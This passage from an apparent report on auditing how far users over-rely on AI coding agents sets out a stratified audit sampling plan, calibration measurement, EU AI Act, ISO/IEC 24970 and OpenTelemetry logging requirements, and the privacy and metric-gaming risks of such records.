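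A simple random sample contains few severe actions. Anthropic estimated in the autonomy study that only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents were irreversible, so 1,000 random audits would include about eight of them. A company can include more by auditing groups of work where severe actions are more likely at a higher rate, as long as it records the audit rate for each group.

| Group | Pieces of work | Chance of audit | Audits | Errors found | Estimated errors |
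|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, irreversible | 160 | All | 160 | 8 | 8 |
| Accepted, other | 19,240 | 1 in 26 | 740 | 18 | 468 |
| Rejected | 600 | 1 in 5 | 120 | 24 | 120 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 1,020 | 50 | 596 |

The company estimates that about 3% of the work was incorrect and that users accepted 476 of the 596 errors, an over-reliance of 80%. Users also rejected about 480 pieces of correct work, an under-reliance of 2.5%. An analyst who forgot the weights would divide the 26 accepted errors in the audits by 50 and report an over-reliance of only 52%.

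This plan takes about as much work as 1,000 simple random audits, but it finds all eight errors among the accepted irreversible actions. The simple random sample would have a 66% chance of missing all eight. The margin on over-reliance also shrinks from 14 points to about nine, mostly because the company examines more of the rejected work.

Measuring calibration requires a further sample. The software could pick one piece of work in 50 at random and ask the user, just after they accept or reject it, how likely it is to be correct. The company should then audit all 400 of these pieces. If the company chose pieces to audit separately, only about 20 would have both a stated confidence and a known outcome, and probably no more than one of those would be incorrect.

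The 400 pieces would contain about 12 errors. This sample is large enough to estimate the agent's accuracy to within about two percentage points and compare it with users' average confidence. Discrimination takes longer to measure, because with 12 errors an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.15. The company should analyse these pieces separately from the other audits, since the two samples have different weights.

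Asking after the decision prevents the question from influencing it, but a user who has just clicked "accept" may overstate their confidence to justify the click. The company could ask half of the questions just before the decision and compare the two sets of answers.

The two samples together require about 1,400 audits a month. At 15 minutes each, they would take 350 hours, or about two full-time jobs. A smaller team of five people who handle 1,000 pieces of work a month would find only 30 errors even if they audited everything. They could combine their results with those of other teams that use the same version of the agent, or plant known errors, as the vendor did in the permission-prompt experiment.

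### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain areas, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that edits code for an online shop would probably fall outside both groups.

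The Act sets few requirements for the logs' contents. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The appliedAI Institute explains that companies have to work out what else to record from their risk assessment and the system's purpose. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on applying these duties, and those guidelines could be more specific.

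The European Commission's *Article 14* page states that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But nobody has to measure whether they do these things. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness duty is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause over-reliance. An audited over-reliance rate would give a regulator firmer evidence than a claim that staff were aware of the problem.

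Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of organisations that use these systems. Six months is long enough for a planned audit, but if an error surfaces after eight months, the record of how the user dealt with the work may be gone.

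The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in more detail. The version in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists human oversight as one trigger for a log entry, and warns that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary, lists what the entries must contain, including details of errors, their severity, times and, where privacy permits, user IDs. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft and that a related European standard was also unfinished.

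OpenTelemetry, a set of open conventions for recording what software does, now covers agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines records for starting an agent, running a workflow and using a tool, though its status is still "Development". The documentation of Axiom, a software vendor, lists fields for the conversation and for the agent's ID, name and description. Greptime (2026) reports that one update added an evaluation event, which could hold the outcome label.

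The table compares the minimal record with the Act, VDE's summary of the ISO/IEC draft, and the OpenTelemetry fields that Axiom and Greptime describe.

| Field | EU AI Act | Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and user | Biometric identification only | User ID where privacy permits | Conversation ID |
| Agent version | Not specified | Component identifiers | Agent ID and name |
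| Work proposed | Not specified | Failed operations | Details of tool calls |
| What the user saw | Not specified | Notices about errors | Not specified |
| User's act and time | Biometric identification only | Interventions, with times | Not specified |
| Outcome | Not specified | Errors the system detects | Evaluation event |
| Severity | Not specified | Severity of errors | Not specified |

None of the three specifies the task type, the permission mode, the user's stated confidence or the chance of audit. A company could follow all three and still be unable to calculate over-reliance, because nobody would have checked a random sample of the accepted work. The ISO/IEC draft does not impose a fixed format, so a company could add the missing fields.

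### Privacy, surveillance and gaming

Saving the agent's work creates the greatest privacy risk, because a script or document may contain passwords or customers' details. In the plan above, the company could keep full copies of only the 7% of work it selects for audit, delete each copy once someone has judged the work, and keep only short coded entries for the rest. But if an error surfaces later in the other work, the company will have no original to examine. Privacy can also make the labels less certain. Anthropic's researchers could not read the conversations behind the autonomy study, so they had to rely on Claude's classifications and check them against internal data where possible.

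Employers might also use the record to grade individual workers. The sampling plan yields too few errors for this, since 50 audited errors among 100 users average one for every two people. Results for a whole team or agent version are more precise and less intrusive. Analysts still need user codes to calculate margins of error, but someone outside management can keep the list that links codes to names. The European Commission says an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This duty does not give workers a veto, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect them better.

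Confidence questions would add little to users' workload. With 400 questions a month among 100 users, each person would answer four, whereas permission prompts could require dozens of decisions a day. Skipped questions are a bigger problem, because busy people may skip more questions and also check less work, which would skew the answers toward careful users. The log should therefore record skipped questions, and the company should audit those cases too. Being asked a question may also make someone check their next piece of work more carefully. Because the software chooses whom to ask at random, the company can test for this by comparing what people do after a question with what others do without one.

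If pay or promotion depends on a score, people will find ways to improve it without judging the agent's work better. Someone judged only on over-reliance can do well by rejecting everything. The Brier score rewards honest answers about a given set of tasks, but a user can improve it by giving the agent only easy tasks. Scoring each type of task separately reduces this incentive. A company that had to publish its over-reliance rate could choose a lenient AI judge to label the accepted work. An outside auditor could recheck a random sample of those labels.

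Giving users their results privately would remove much of the reason to cheat and might improve their judgement. But they would probably learn much more slowly than Li and Steyvers's participants did, because they would get only four results a month, each about two weeks late.
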